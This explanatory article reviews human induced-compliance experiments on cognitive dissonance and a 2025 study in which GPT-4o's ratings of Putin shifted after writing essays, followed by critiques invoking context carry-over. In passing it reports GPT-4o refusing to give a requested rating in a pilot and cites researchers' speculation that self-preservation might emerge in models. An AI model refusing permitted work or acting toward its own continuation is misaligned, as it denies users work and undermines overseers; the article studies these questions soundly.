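# Cognitive-dissonance-like attitude shifts in language models

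## Induced compliance: the human experiments and the theories behind them

In 2025 psychologists reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after writing an essay supporting him and less favourably after writing one opposing him. Both shifts were larger when the researchers told the model it could freely choose which essay to write.

The pattern resembles a classic finding about people, which psychologists usually explain by cognitive dissonance. In the theory Leon Festinger published in 1957, dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent cognitions, and it motivates a person to change one of them. A cognition can be any belief, opinion or piece of knowledge, including the knowledge of what one has just done. Psychologists mostly study the effect through induced compliance, a procedure in which the experimenter leads a participant to argue for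 a position and then asks for the participant's own attitude. Whether GPT-4o's behaviour is human-like depends partly on what humans do in this procedure, which is less settled than it appears in the textbook account.

### One dollar or twenty

Before Festinger, psychologists knew that people who improvise a speech for a view they reject tend to move towards that view, and move further than people who only listen to the speech or read out a prepared one. The usual explanation was that speakers are convinced by the arguments they have to think up. Festinger's theory explained the shift differently and made a prediction that the older explanation did not.

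Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, wrote the prediction as a ratio. When a person has said something they do not believe, let D be the sum of the cognitions that clash with having said it, and C the sum of those that fit with it, such as a payment or a threat. Dissonance is then a function of D / (D + C). With made-up numbers, if D is 4, raising C from 1 to 12 lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.25. So a generous payment should leave the person fairly comfortable. A payment just large enough to get them to lie should leave the most dissonance, and the easiest way to reduce it is to start believing what they said.

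To test this, they brought 71 male students from Stanford's introductory psychology course into a two-hour experiment on "Measures of Performance". Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half-hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat by with a stopwatch and made notes for show. The only purpose of the hour was to give everyone the same dull experience.

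The experimenter then told each student that the study compared people who arrived with no expectations, like the student himself, with people who had first heard from a hired assistant that the tasks were great fun. Nothing more happened to the control group. The experimenter told the others, with rehearsed embarrassment, that the assistant could not come that day, and offered each of them either one dollar or twenty to stand in. The student took the money, signed a receipt and went to tell a young woman waiting in the office how enjoyable the tasks had been. She was posing as the next participant but worked for the experimenters. When she objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, most students insisted that it was really very interesting.

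Finally, the students were interviewed for what they thought was a separate survey by the psychology department. The interviewer did not know how much each student had received. Among other things, the interviewer asked them to rate how interesting and enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

The control group averaged −0.45. Students who had lied for twenty dollars averaged −0.05, which was not significantly different. Students who had lied for one dollar averaged +1.35, significantly higher than both the control group (t = 2.48, .02 level) and the twenty-dollar group (t = 2.22, .03 level). Opinion changed more with the smaller reward, as the ratio predicts.

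Each of these averages is based on 20 students, after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data of 11 others. They excluded seven of the 27 students in the one-dollar group and four of the 24 in the twenty-dollar group. Some of the 11 had refused the job, and two had told the woman the truth. These were plausibly the people least likely to talk themselves into liking the pegs, so excluding them could tilt the comparison towards the predicted result. The essay experiments have the same problem.

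### From payment to choice

Smaller payments did not always produce more attitude change. In an essay experiment by Milton Rosenberg, people who were paid more changed their attitudes more, as one would expect if money simply rewards the new opinion. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, suspected that Rosenberg's procedure had inadvertently reduced his participants' freedom to refuse. In their first experiment, people who felt free to decline changed more when the payment was small, and people with less freedom changed more when it was large. In the second, they followed Rosenberg's procedure closely and reproduced his result, then altered it to make refusing a real option and reproduced Festinger's. The dissonance pattern, in which smaller payments produce more change, appeared only if people knew the amount while they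 could still back out.

The experiments behind this apparent resolution used small groups. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 55 people in the first experiment and 50 in the second, with ten or eleven in each condition. Other work soon added further requirements for the dissonance effect. In *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution*, 108 women told a waiting participant that a dull task was interesting, and the effect appeared only when the speaker had a choice and the lie did some harm.

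Later experimenters mostly stopped using payment but kept the element of choice. According to *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, choice became the central condition because it seemed to separate dissonance from rival explanations. The typical task became writing a counter-attitudinal essay, which argues for a position the writer does not hold. For example, a student might argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. The experimenter then records the student's stated attitude, meaning the evaluation a person (or, later on, a model) gives when asked.

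Two comparisons matter in such an experiment, and much of the dispute about GPT-4o comes from confusing them. The essay effect is how far writers' stated attitudes shift towards the position in the essay they just wrote, compared with writers of a control essay on an unrelated subject. The choice effect is the extra shift among writers who were told they could choose, compared with writers who were ordered to write, and an experiment can find an essay effect without a choice effect.

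Experimenters create the impression of choice with a short script. The script used in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) came from a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. Every student first read that a university committee was considering a policy change. Those assigned to write a counter-attitudinal essay also read that the committee had finished collecting arguments against the change and now needed arguments in favour. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter then told the student to begin. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter described participation as voluntary, added that "it's completely up to you", and waited for the student to agree aloud. The student also signed a form stating that the compensation did not depend on writing the essay, and ticked a box to allow or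 forbid its release to the committee. Both conditions push students towards writing the essay, but only those in the low-choice condition can tell themselves afterwards that they had no say in it.

### Why an attitude might follow an essay

Four theories compete to explain the classic result. All four predict a choice effect, but for different reasons, so a choice effect alone doesn't show which theory is right.

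In Festinger's account, being ordered to write an essay is a cognition that fits with having written it, so it adds to C in the ratio. A writer who chooses freely lacks that cognition, so dissonance is higher and the attitude shifts further. On a strict reading, choice affects only the size of the shift, because an ordered essay is still inconsistent with the writer's opinion and should still produce some change. Several of Festinger's successors made choice a necessary condition. Both versions require discomfort, because people change their attitudes to relieve it.

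In Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory, the essay conflicts with the writer's view of themselves as a sensible and honest person. A sensible person does not volunteer to argue for higher fees they would have to pay. Someone acting under orders can keep that self-image, so choice should matter a good deal, and most for people who think well of themselves.

Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory also starts from the self but doesn't assume a need for consistency. It holds that people want to feel they are generally good and capable. Choosing to write an embarrassing essay threatens this feeling, and changing the attitude is one way to repair it. Affirming an unrelated value they care about should work too. Steele therefore predicts that the choice effect shrinks or vanishes after such an affirmation, even though the essay and the opinion still contradict each other. Steele and Liu reported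 this result in 1983. Sleegers and colleagues list 76 people over six conditions for one of Steele and Liu's studies and 24 people over four conditions for another, so the evidence is thin by current standards. The theory also reverses Aronson's prediction about self-esteem, since people with a high opinion of themselves have more sources of self-worth to draw on and less need to change their minds about fees.

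Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains attitude change without discomfort. In this theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. A student who remembers praising the peg-turning for one dollar concludes that it cannot have been so bad, while a student who received twenty dollars can explain the praise by the money. Similarly, people take an essay they wrote as evidence of what they think only if they wrote it freely.

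Experimenters in the 1970s tried to decide between Bem's self-perception theory and Festinger's dissonance theory but failed, partly because each theory could explain the results that supported the other. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that self-perception explains attitude change after behaviour that agrees with a person's existing attitude, while dissonance explains it after behaviour that goes against that attitude. The distinction is relevant to GPT-4o, which wrote essays on both sides of the same question.

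The older idea that people persuade themselves by thinking up arguments also remained in use. Self-persuasion requires only that the writer produce reasons and find some of them good, which can happen under orders and without discomfort or any inference from one's own conduct. Of the explanations here, only this one predicts that writing the essay will shift attitudes but gives no reason to expect a larger shift when the writer freely chose to write it.

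### The multilab replication

Vaidis and colleagues set out to repeat Croyle and Cooper's experiment on a scale that could settle whether the choice effect is real. The original had 30 participants, ten to a group, and found an enormous effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation) of 2.40. Two meta-analyses of induced-compliance research had estimated 0.81 and 0.51, still large for social psychology. The replication team planned for much smaller effects. To have a 95% chance of getting all four of its main comparisons right if the choice effect were only 0.20 and the essay effect 0.25, it needed 1,760 participants. The 39 participating laboratories, in 19 countries, recruited 4,898. The team fixed the design and analyses, and expert reviewers approved them, before data collection.

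In most laboratories the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Two groups wrote essays in favour of it, one after the high-choice script and the other after a plain instruction. A third group heard the high-choice script but wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics that a future committee might look into. In 37 of the laboratories the students had rated the policy at least a week earlier, hidden among other questions, so the team could measure change as well as final attitude. After exclusions, the analysis of final attitudes covered 3,822 students and the analysis of change covered 2,724.

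| Mean score | Essay for the policy, high choice | Essay for the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude to the policy after the essay (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier rating (points) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

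Students who heard the high-choice script before writing in favor of the policy felt considerably freer to decline than those who were ordered to write (d = 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.84), but the two groups' attitudes were about the same. The effect of choice was d = −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) on the final rating and 0.017 (−0.071 to 0.11) on change since the first session. These intervals rule out an effect close to the meta-analytic figures, but not a very small one.

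Students who wrote for the policy under high choice did become more favourable to it than those who wrote a neutral essay, with d = 0.26 for the final rating (interval 0.18 to 0.34) and d = 0.31 for change (0.22 to 0.41). The difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale. The one-point rise in the first column of the table overstates the effect, because the neutral group's ratings also rose by half a point between sessions. After arguing for higher fees, the students still firmly opposed them, at 2.60 out of 9.

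The team also reran the comparisons as older studies had done, excluding people who had refused or had included arguments for the wrong side. This removed 11% of the high-choice essay writers and 6% of the low-choice ones. Such uneven losses can create a spurious choice effect, because the strongest opponents of a policy are the most likely to defy the instruction and the least likely to change their minds. Even so, the choice effect stayed at d = 0.015. The results also did not vary significantly between laboratories, which is evidence against the idea that a few inexperienced teams had carried out the procedure badly.

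The surviving essay effect is harder to interpret. Sleegers, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, took it as some support for the core of the theory, and it fits a version of Festinger's theory in which inconsistency alone is enough. Students in both counter-attitudinal groups also felt more discomfort than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.22 for high choice against neutral) and considerably more conflict (d = 0.58). Vaidis and colleagues count this as evidence against self-perception theory, which involves no discomfort.

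Their own follow-up analysis weakens that argument. If discomfort drives attitude change, controlling for it statistically should shrink the essay effect, but doing so made the effect larger. Within the high-choice group, students who felt worse while writing ended up less favourable to the policy. The analysis was exploratory, and students reported their feelings only after giving their attitudes, so it cannot rule out dissonance. Still, the discomfort students feel while writing may have nothing to do with why their attitudes change. Self-persuasion could also explain the essay effect, because students who wrote the neutral essay neither contradicted their own opinions nor spent time thinking up reasons for higher fees. The missing choice effect is hard to explain under any of the four theories above, including Bem's.

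### The argument over perceived choice

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the replication data, grouping students by how free they said they had felt instead of by the script they had heard. On this analysis choice did matter, because students who had written in favor of the policy brought their attitudes into line with the essay only if they reported high freedom. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the old script may no longer affect how free students feel, now that consent forms stress voluntary participation and people click through "choices" about browser cookies every day. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones raised the related objection that the low-choice group's average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so these students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance.

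Sleegers and colleagues answered both points. They compared the replication with earlier studies that had reported perceived choice, and found that the figure for its low-choice condition was indeed on the high side. But nine of those studies had even higher figures, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. The reanalysis was not planned in advance and is correlational. Students with strong opinions about fees might both feel less free while arguing against them and be harder to persuade. People who generally feel in control of their lives might report more freedom and also change their minds more readily. In the neutral-essay group, more perceived freedom went with less favourable change, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

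The order of the questions is another reason for doubt. Students rated their freedom after they had rated the policy, so someone who had just become more favorable to higher fees might well have remembered writing the essay freely. The randomly assigned script also changed the feeling of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale but had no measurable effect on attitudes. If the feeling caused attitude change in a graded way, the two groups' attitudes should have differed too. The Harmon-Joneses can avoid this problem by supposing that both groups had already crossed a threshold, but then it is odd that the reanalysis finds perceived freedom mattering so much within those same groups.

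The older literature is not strong enough to outweigh the replication. Sleegers and colleagues tabulated 104 studies that combined a counter-attitudinal essay with a manipulation of choice. Excluding their own, the studies averaged fewer than 17 people per condition. None of the earlier studies was preregistered, and only two had shared their data. A two-group comparison needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. Still, nobody has ruled out that a better script would bring the choice effect back. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, adds evidence from conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies, where forced or effortful participation did not produce the expected loyalty. None of that evidence comes from a randomised comparison of chosen with ordered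 essays, so it bears more on dissonance theory in general than on the choice effect.

GPT-4o's ratings shift more after a "free" choice, which matches the textbook account of human behavior but not the results from the nearly 4,000 students in the largest test of that account.

### Context windows, role tags and repeated sampling

Several parts of the experiment mean something different when the subject is a chat model rather than a student. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The context window is all the text the model can use to compute these probabilities, and in an ordinary conversation it holds everything so far, including the model's own replies. The model's internal parameters do not change during the conversation,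 and a new conversation starts from nothing unless the product adds some form of stored memory. So when GPT-4o rates Putin after writing about him, the full essay is part of the input from which it computes the rating, whereas a student has only a memory of what they wrote.

The model receives the conversation as a single text, in which role tags mark what came from the user and what came from the assistant. Apart from style and content, these tags are the only sign of who wrote what. An experimenter can therefore place another author's essay under the assistant's tag, or present the model's own essay as the user's. Neither is possible with a student.

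A language model samples each word at random, so the same prompt can produce a different essay and rating each time. To build a sample, researchers open hundreds of fresh conversations, give some one instruction and others another, and compare the average ratings. A rating taken before the essay would stay in the context window and could influence the rating taken afterward, so researchers usually use separate conversations with a control essay instead of measuring before and after.

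A sample of this kind shows how much one model's answers vary, whereas a sample of students shows how much people differ from each other. This matters because effect sizes depend on the spread of the ratings. In the replication, a difference of 0.46 points gave d = 0.26 because students' ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 1.8. If a model's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference would give d = 0.92. A larger d for a model can therefore mean that its answers are more uniform, so it is safer to also compare the shifts in scale points, allowing for the length of the scale.

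## What GPT-4o did after writing essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an adapted version of the essay experiment on GPT-4o. The five-person team included Mahzarin Banaji, a Harvard social psychologist known for her work on implicit bias; Steven Lehr, whose company helps employers use machine learning in personnel decisions; and Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the dissonance researchers who had objected to the multilab replication's conclusions. The team posted a preprint in January 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper that May.

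The team ran both studies through the ordinary ChatGPT website, Study 1 from 14 to 20 October 2024 and Study 2 from 22 October to 1 November, so the results describe GPT-4o as OpenAI served it that autumn. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, which may respond differently to earlier text. For example, *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o rated a defendant's guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, and that the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

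### One conversation

Each conversation began with a researcher telling GPT-4o that the team was preparing materials for a future study and asking for an essay of about 600 words. Depending on the condition, the essay was to present Putin as a good leader, present him as a bad leader, or discuss the normal distribution in statistics. In Study 1, the researchers always told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but hinted at which kind of essay they needed. If GPT-4o refused to write the essay, which was rare, they discarded the conversation and ran it again.

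In the control condition, GPT-4o rated Putin after writing an essay of similar length about the normal distribution. That essay differs from a pro-Putin essay in subject as well as viewpoint, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the shift comes merely from having discussed Putin at length. A balanced essay about him would have shown this. Comparing the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions avoids the problem because both essays are about him.

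After the essay, the researcher thanked GPT-4o and announced an "unrelated task". The researcher asked it to disregard the previous task and estimate several of Putin's qualities from its broad knowledge of the world, giving its "true perceptions". This wording was meant to reduce demand inference, which means guessing from a request what answer the requester wants and giving it. For example, a chatbot might infer that someone who asks for an essay praising Putin likes him, and adjust its ratings to match. The wording can't guarantee that demand inference has gone, because the original request and the essay are still in the context window. But an essay effect that persists despite these instructions is more convincing than one found without them.

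GPT-4o then rated Putin on four questions: how good a leader he is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary or short-sighted he is. Each question used a scale from 1 to 7, with labels such as "very bad" at one end, "neither good nor bad" in the middle and "very good" at the other. GPT-4o could give values between whole numbers.

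The researchers asked one of the four questions, recorded the answer, then edited their message to replace that question with the next one. Editing a message in ChatGPT starts a new branch of the conversation, which removes the replaced question and its answer from the context window. The four ratings therefore could not influence each other, but all four followed the same essay, so the sample size is the number of conversations, not the number of ratings.

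### Scoring the answers

GPT-4o answered in sentences as well as numbers, and sometimes the two did not match. For example, it might place Putin between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The researchers had not foreseen this, so they decided to score every answer twice, once by the number and once by the words, and to use the average in the main analysis. Two coders scored the answers independently. They departed from GPT-4o's number only when it had used the exact labels of the scale and those labels clearly implied a different number.

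To combine the four questions, the researchers standardised each question's ratings by subtracting their average over the whole study and dividing by their standard deviation. They then averaged the four standardised ratings and standardised the result. A conversation with a combined score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average for that study. Judging by the averages for the separate questions, one unit of the combined score corresponds to roughly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale.

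GPT-4o's ratings also seemed to vary by account and by day. In pilot studies, it rated Putin consistently lower in one account than in another, and the researchers guessed that OpenAI was serving different versions of the model to different users. If most of the anti-Putin conversations had come from an account with lower ratings, the result could have looked like an effect of the essays. The researchers therefore ran the conversations in groups containing one from each condition, and ran each group within a single account on a single day.

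### Study 1: the essay effect

Study 1 had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. After the control essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership at 3.91 on average (SD = 0.43), just below the neutral point. The average was 4.71 after a pro-Putin essay (SD = 0.45) and 3.17 after an anti-Putin essay (SD = 0.48). The differences from the control were d = 1.83 for the pro-Putin essay and d = 1.62 for the anti-Putin essay.

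GPT-4o's ratings shifted most on Putin's impact on Russia. It rated his impact 3.03 ("slightly negative") after the control essay, 4.57 after a pro-Putin essay and 2.44 after an anti-Putin one. Its rating of his economic policies rose from 4.67 to 5.23 after a pro-Putin essay and fell to 4.07 after an anti-Putin one. The control average for his vision was already 5.05, and a pro-Putin essay raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.11, while an anti-Putin essay lowered it by 0.61.

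The two essays each moved the combined rating by almost exactly one standard unit, in opposite directions. The paper describes both studies as preregistered, but the researchers registered the plan for Study 1 on 21 October, the day after they finished collecting its data. They say they had not yet looked at the data. They registered Study 2 before collecting any data for it.

### Study 2: adding an order

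Study 2 repeated the three essays with two kinds of request, for a total of 900 conversations split evenly among six conditions. Half of the requests used the free-choice wording from Study 1, and the other half told GPT-4o which essay it must write. The table gives the effect sizes and the average combined score in each condition, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Study 1, free choice | Study 2, ordered | Study 2, free choice |
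|---|---|---|---|
| After a pro-Putin essay | 1.035 (0.447) | 0.846 (0.407) | 1.241 (0.397) |
| After the control essay | −0.002 (0.509) | −0.100 (0.528) | 0.005 (0.497) |
| After an anti-Putin essay | −1.033 (0.632) | −0.913 (0.654) | −1.081 (0.678) |
| d, pro-Putin against control | 2.16 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| d, anti-Putin against control | 1.80 | 1.37 | 1.83 |
| d, pro-Putin against anti-Putin | 3.78 | 3.23 | 4.18 |

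Comparing the gap between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions with and without free choice separates the choice effect from the essay effect. When GPT-4o was ordered to write an essay, the gap was 0.846 − (−0.913) = 1.759 standard units. With the free-choice wording, it was 1.241 − (−1.081) = 2.322. The difference, 0.563, is the choice effect for both essays together. Its standard error is 0.09, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.74, so the choice effect is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

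The offer of choice also accounts for the smaller part of the result. Without it, the gap was about three quarters as large (1.759/2.322 = 0.76), so the offer widened the gap by about a third. Averaged over the four questions, the gap on the seven-point scale was 1.04 points when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay and 1.39 when it had a free choice. The increase of about 0.35 points combines the effects of two essays that shifted ratings in opposite directions.

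The choice effect was nearly the same size for both essays after adjusting for the control group, but without that adjustment most of it appears to come from the pro-Putin essays. Ratings after pro-Putin essays were 0.395 units higher with free choice than in the ordered condition, while ratings after anti-Putin essays were only 0.168 lower. Control ratings were also 0.105 higher with the free-choice wording, and subtracting that difference gives an increase of 0.290 for the pro-Putin essay and a decrease of 0.273 for the anti-Putin one. There is no obvious reason why offering GPT-4o a choice of what to write about the normal distribution would raise its ratings of Putin. The control difference may be chance (P = 0.08), in which case the close match between the two adjusted effects is partly chance too.

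The choice effect was also uneven across the four questions.

| Average rating in Study 2 (1–7) | Anti-Putin, ordered | Anti-Putin, free choice | Control, ordered | Control, free choice | Pro-Putin, ordered | Pro-Putin, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.24 | 3.10 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.84 | 2.85 | 3.82 | 4.37 |
| Economic policies | 4.19 | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.35 | 5.13 | 5.18 |
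| Vision | 4.48 | 4.50 | 5.11 | 5.18 | 5.19 | 5.27 |

Free choice significantly increased the effect of both essays only for ratings of Putin's overall leadership. It also increased the effect of the pro-Putin essay on ratings of his impact on Russia and the effect of the anti-Putin essay on ratings of his economic policies, but it made no clear difference for vision. The essay effect was more general, though the ordered comparisons with the control fell just short of significance for the pro-Putin essay on vision and the anti-Putin essay on the economy.

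The improvised scoring does not change the main result. The choice effect is 0.536 with only GPT-4o's numbers and 0.583 with only its words. The scoring does affect some finer comparisons. With the numbers alone, GPT-4o did not rate Putin's leadership significantly lower after a freely chosen anti-Putin essay than after an ordered one (3.21 against 3.28). With the words alone, the difference was larger and clearly significant (2.98 against 3.20).

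The free-choice conditions of Study 2 repeated the wording of Study 1, so comparing them gives some idea of how stable GPT-4o was. Its control rating of Putin's economic policies fell from 4.67 to 4.35, almost as large a change in scale points as the whole choice effect. But the effect of the essays held steady, with a gap of 1.39 points between the pro-Putin and anti-Putin conditions in both studies, averaged over the four questions. The researchers had feared that the general level of the ratings would drift, and because it did, running the conversations in matched groups was worthwhile.

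### Why the effect sizes are so large

In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, Lehr called the essays' effects on GPT-4o statistically "enormous" and said that human opinions of a public figure rarely move so much after 600 words. The article also says that GPT-4o shifted much further than people do.

GPT-4o shifted more than the students in the multilab replication, but how much more depends on the measure. After a freely chosen pro-Putin essay, GPT-4o's combined score differed from the control by d = 2.75, more than ten times the students' d = 0.26. As a share of the rating scale's length, GPT-4o's shift was only about twice as large. Averaged over the four questions, its ratings rose by 0.79 points on a scale spanning six points, or 13% of the scale. The students' ratings were 0.46 points higher on a scale spanning eight points, or 6% of the scale.

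Most of the discrepancy arises because a single model's ratings vary less than those of a group of students. GPT-4o's leadership ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with nearly 1.8 for the students. The closest human equivalent would be one student writing the essay and giving a rating 150 times, with no memory of earlier attempts.

The ratings of Putin's economic policies show the problem within Study 2. The pro-Putin essay raised them by 0.81 points when the model was ordered to write it and by 0.82 points when it had free choice. Yet d was lower with free choice, at 1.60 rather than 1.67, because the ratings in those conditions varied slightly more. In an extreme case, a pilot study with 15 conversations per condition produced d = 18.8 from a gap of 2.9 points, because nearly all the ratings within a condition were the same.

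This is a general difficulty in running psychology experiments on a single model. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers repeated a set of well-known psychology studies on the older GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the studies because the model gave what it seemed to treat as the correct answer, with little or no variation. The spread of answers also depends on how much randomness the software allows when it selects each word, which OpenAI controls in ChatGPT. If OpenAI reduced the randomness, d would probably increase even if the average ratings stayed the same.

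Combining the four questions inflates d further, because random variation in the separate ratings partly cancels out. The combined d was 2.75, while the d for individual questions in the same comparison ranged from 0.29 for vision to 2.31 for impact on Russia.

Even the comparison in scale points is only rough. The students were judging a policy that would cost them money and that most of them firmly opposed, whereas GPT-4o was rating a foreign politician on several qualities. GPT-4o's ratings also fell well short of the views in its essays. The researchers had another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, estimate how an essay's writer would rate Putin's leadership. For the freely chosen essays, its estimates were 6.55 (pro-Putin) and 1.19 (anti-Putin). GPT-4o's own ratings moved from the control average a little over a quarter of the way towards those figures.

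The very small P values show that more conversations with the same model and wording would very probably produce the same pattern, but not that other models or wordings would. In this respect, the 900 conversations are more like 900 measurements of one participant than measurements of 900 participants.

### Whether the essays opposed an existing attitude

The students who wrote in favour of higher fees were clearly arguing against their own opinion, but it is much less clear that GPT-4o was. The researchers did not ask for its opinion of Putin before the essay, so the best evidence of a prior attitude is the ratings it gave after the control essay.

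In Study 2 those ratings averaged almost exactly 4, the neutral point of the scale, across the four questions. They were a little below neutral for overall leadership, about one point below for Putin's impact on Russia, slightly above for his economic policies and about one point above for vision. A pro-Putin essay therefore clearly contradicted GPT-4o's stated attitude only on his impact on Russia, and an anti-Putin essay only on his vision. Even the conflict over vision is doubtful, because one can consistently regard a leader as both visionary and bad.

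The neutral averages may not represent an opinion. Developers train chat models to be careful about contested political questions, and a rating near 4 is a safe answer. In a pilot study through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o refused to rate Putin's leadership in all 20 conversations where it had written the control essay under orders. It may have had no firm attitude for either essay to contradict. If so, the experiment comes closer to measuring how an attitude forms than how one changes.

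After writing an anti-Putin essay under orders, GPT-4o lowered its rating of Putin's impact on Russia from 2.84 to 2.28, further in the direction it already leaned. Festinger's theory does not predict this shift, because an essay that agrees with the writer's opinion should not cause dissonance. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper attributed shifts of this kind to self-perception, and Bem's self-perception theory applies most naturally to people without a clear opinion. Self-persuasion could also produce such a shift, since thinking up arguments can strengthen a view as well as reverse it.

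If the choice effect came from something like dissonance, it should be largest where the essay most contradicted the control rating. The results for the pro-Putin essay fit this prediction. Measured against the controls, free choice added 0.54 points to the rating of Putin's impact on Russia, where GPT-4o started out most negative, 0.21 points to the rating of his leadership, and almost nothing to the ratings of his economic policies and vision, where it started out positive. The results for the anti-Putin essay don't follow the same pattern. Free choice made a difference of about 0.3 points on both leadership and the economy and almost none on Putin's impact on Russia, which is still compatible with dissonance. But it also made almost no difference on vision, where GPT-4o started out most favourable and the essay should have caused the most conflict.

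The part that fits could also have a simpler explanation. GPT-4o seldom rated Putin much above 5, so ratings of the economy and vision that had already passed 5 after an ordered essay had little room to rise. With only four questions about one politician, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A better test would use a subject on which the control ratings are far from neutral, so that one essay clearly opposes the model's stated attitude and the other agrees with it.

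### The claim of a functional analog of selfhood

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "manifests a functional analog of humanlike selfhood". Here "functional" means only that something in the model affects its behaviour the way a sense of self affects a person's, whatever is going on inside. They add that it is still unclear how closely the behaviour matches the mechanisms of human attitude change.

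The researchers do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious, has free will, or experiences dissonance as people do. They think the effects most likely reflect "emergent mimicry" of human characteristics, meaning that the model picked up some of the psychology of the people whose writing it learned from. They found this surprising because, unlike group stereotypes, a need for consistency was not known to be embedded in language. The preprint's title referred to "cognitive consistency", which covers both dissonance and self-perception, while the published title refers to "cognitive dissonance". The change makes the paper sound more committed to dissonance as the explanation, although the experiment can't distinguish it from self-perception.

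The argument for an analog of selfhood rests on the choice effect. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay effect could come from context carry-over, the influence of earlier text's content or tone on later answers, regardless of who wrote it. A model that has just written 600 words praising Putin might simply stay favorable to him. But they argue that this influence should be equally strong whether or not the model chose to write the essay. If choice makes a difference, they reason, something must register the essay as its own choice, and this requires a self, at least as a point of reference.

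The argument therefore applies to only about a quarter of the gap between the two essays. Its weakest step is inferring a self from the model's sensitivity to choice. As in Bem's theory, an onlooker who reads that someone freely chose to praise Putin will conclude that the writer probably likes him, and will be less sure if the writer was following orders. A language model that has learned this rule about people could apply it to whoever wrote the essay in its context window, and produce a choice effect without representing that writer as itself. Lehr and colleagues might count this as a functional analog too, but then the phrase means little more than that the model's answers follow a human pattern.

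Some of their other statements claim more than "mimicry". They write that GPT-4o has developed the kernels of a human-like motivational drive towards consistency. They also describe the result as an AI acquiring facets of personhood that its creators did not intend, and warn that self-preservation or aggression might emerge in the same way. In the Harvard Gazette, Banaji said that a machine should not care whether it acted freely or under instruction, but that GPT did. The two studies recorded only essays and ratings, which offer little direct support for these claims. Evidence of a drive would have to include other behavior, such as GPT-4o removing an inconsistency without being asked anything.

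In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject even the modest version of the claim, partly because they found that GPT-4o's ratings also shift after it is given an essay it did not write.

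## How earlier text in a conversation shifts later answers

If GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shift after an essay that someone else wrote, the shift can't depend entirely on GPT-4o having written the essay. The simplest explanation is context carry-over, in which earlier text affects later answers because a language model generates each word based on the text before it. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a self or a need for consistency.

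### From the essay to the rating

The model computes its rating from the original request, the essay, the announcement of an unrelated task, and the question with its scale. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where p is probability, x is the question, y is the answer, c is the text before the question, and ∅ is an empty context. The model's parameters are the same in both expressions, so any difference has to come from c. In the GPT-4o studies, every rating followed an essay of some kind, so the researchers were comparing different versions of c.

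Earlier text changes the probabilities because it helps predict what comes next. In the books, articles and web pages a model learns from, an author who has praised a politician for several paragraphs rarely goes on to call him a terrible leader. A model trained to predict such text learns to give a favourable verdict a higher probability after praise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after a control essay the model gives a rating of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20, for an average of 3.95. If a pro-Putin essay changes these to 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, the average becomes 4.60. The model can give any of these ratings after either essay, but it gives a 5 more often after the pro-Putin one.

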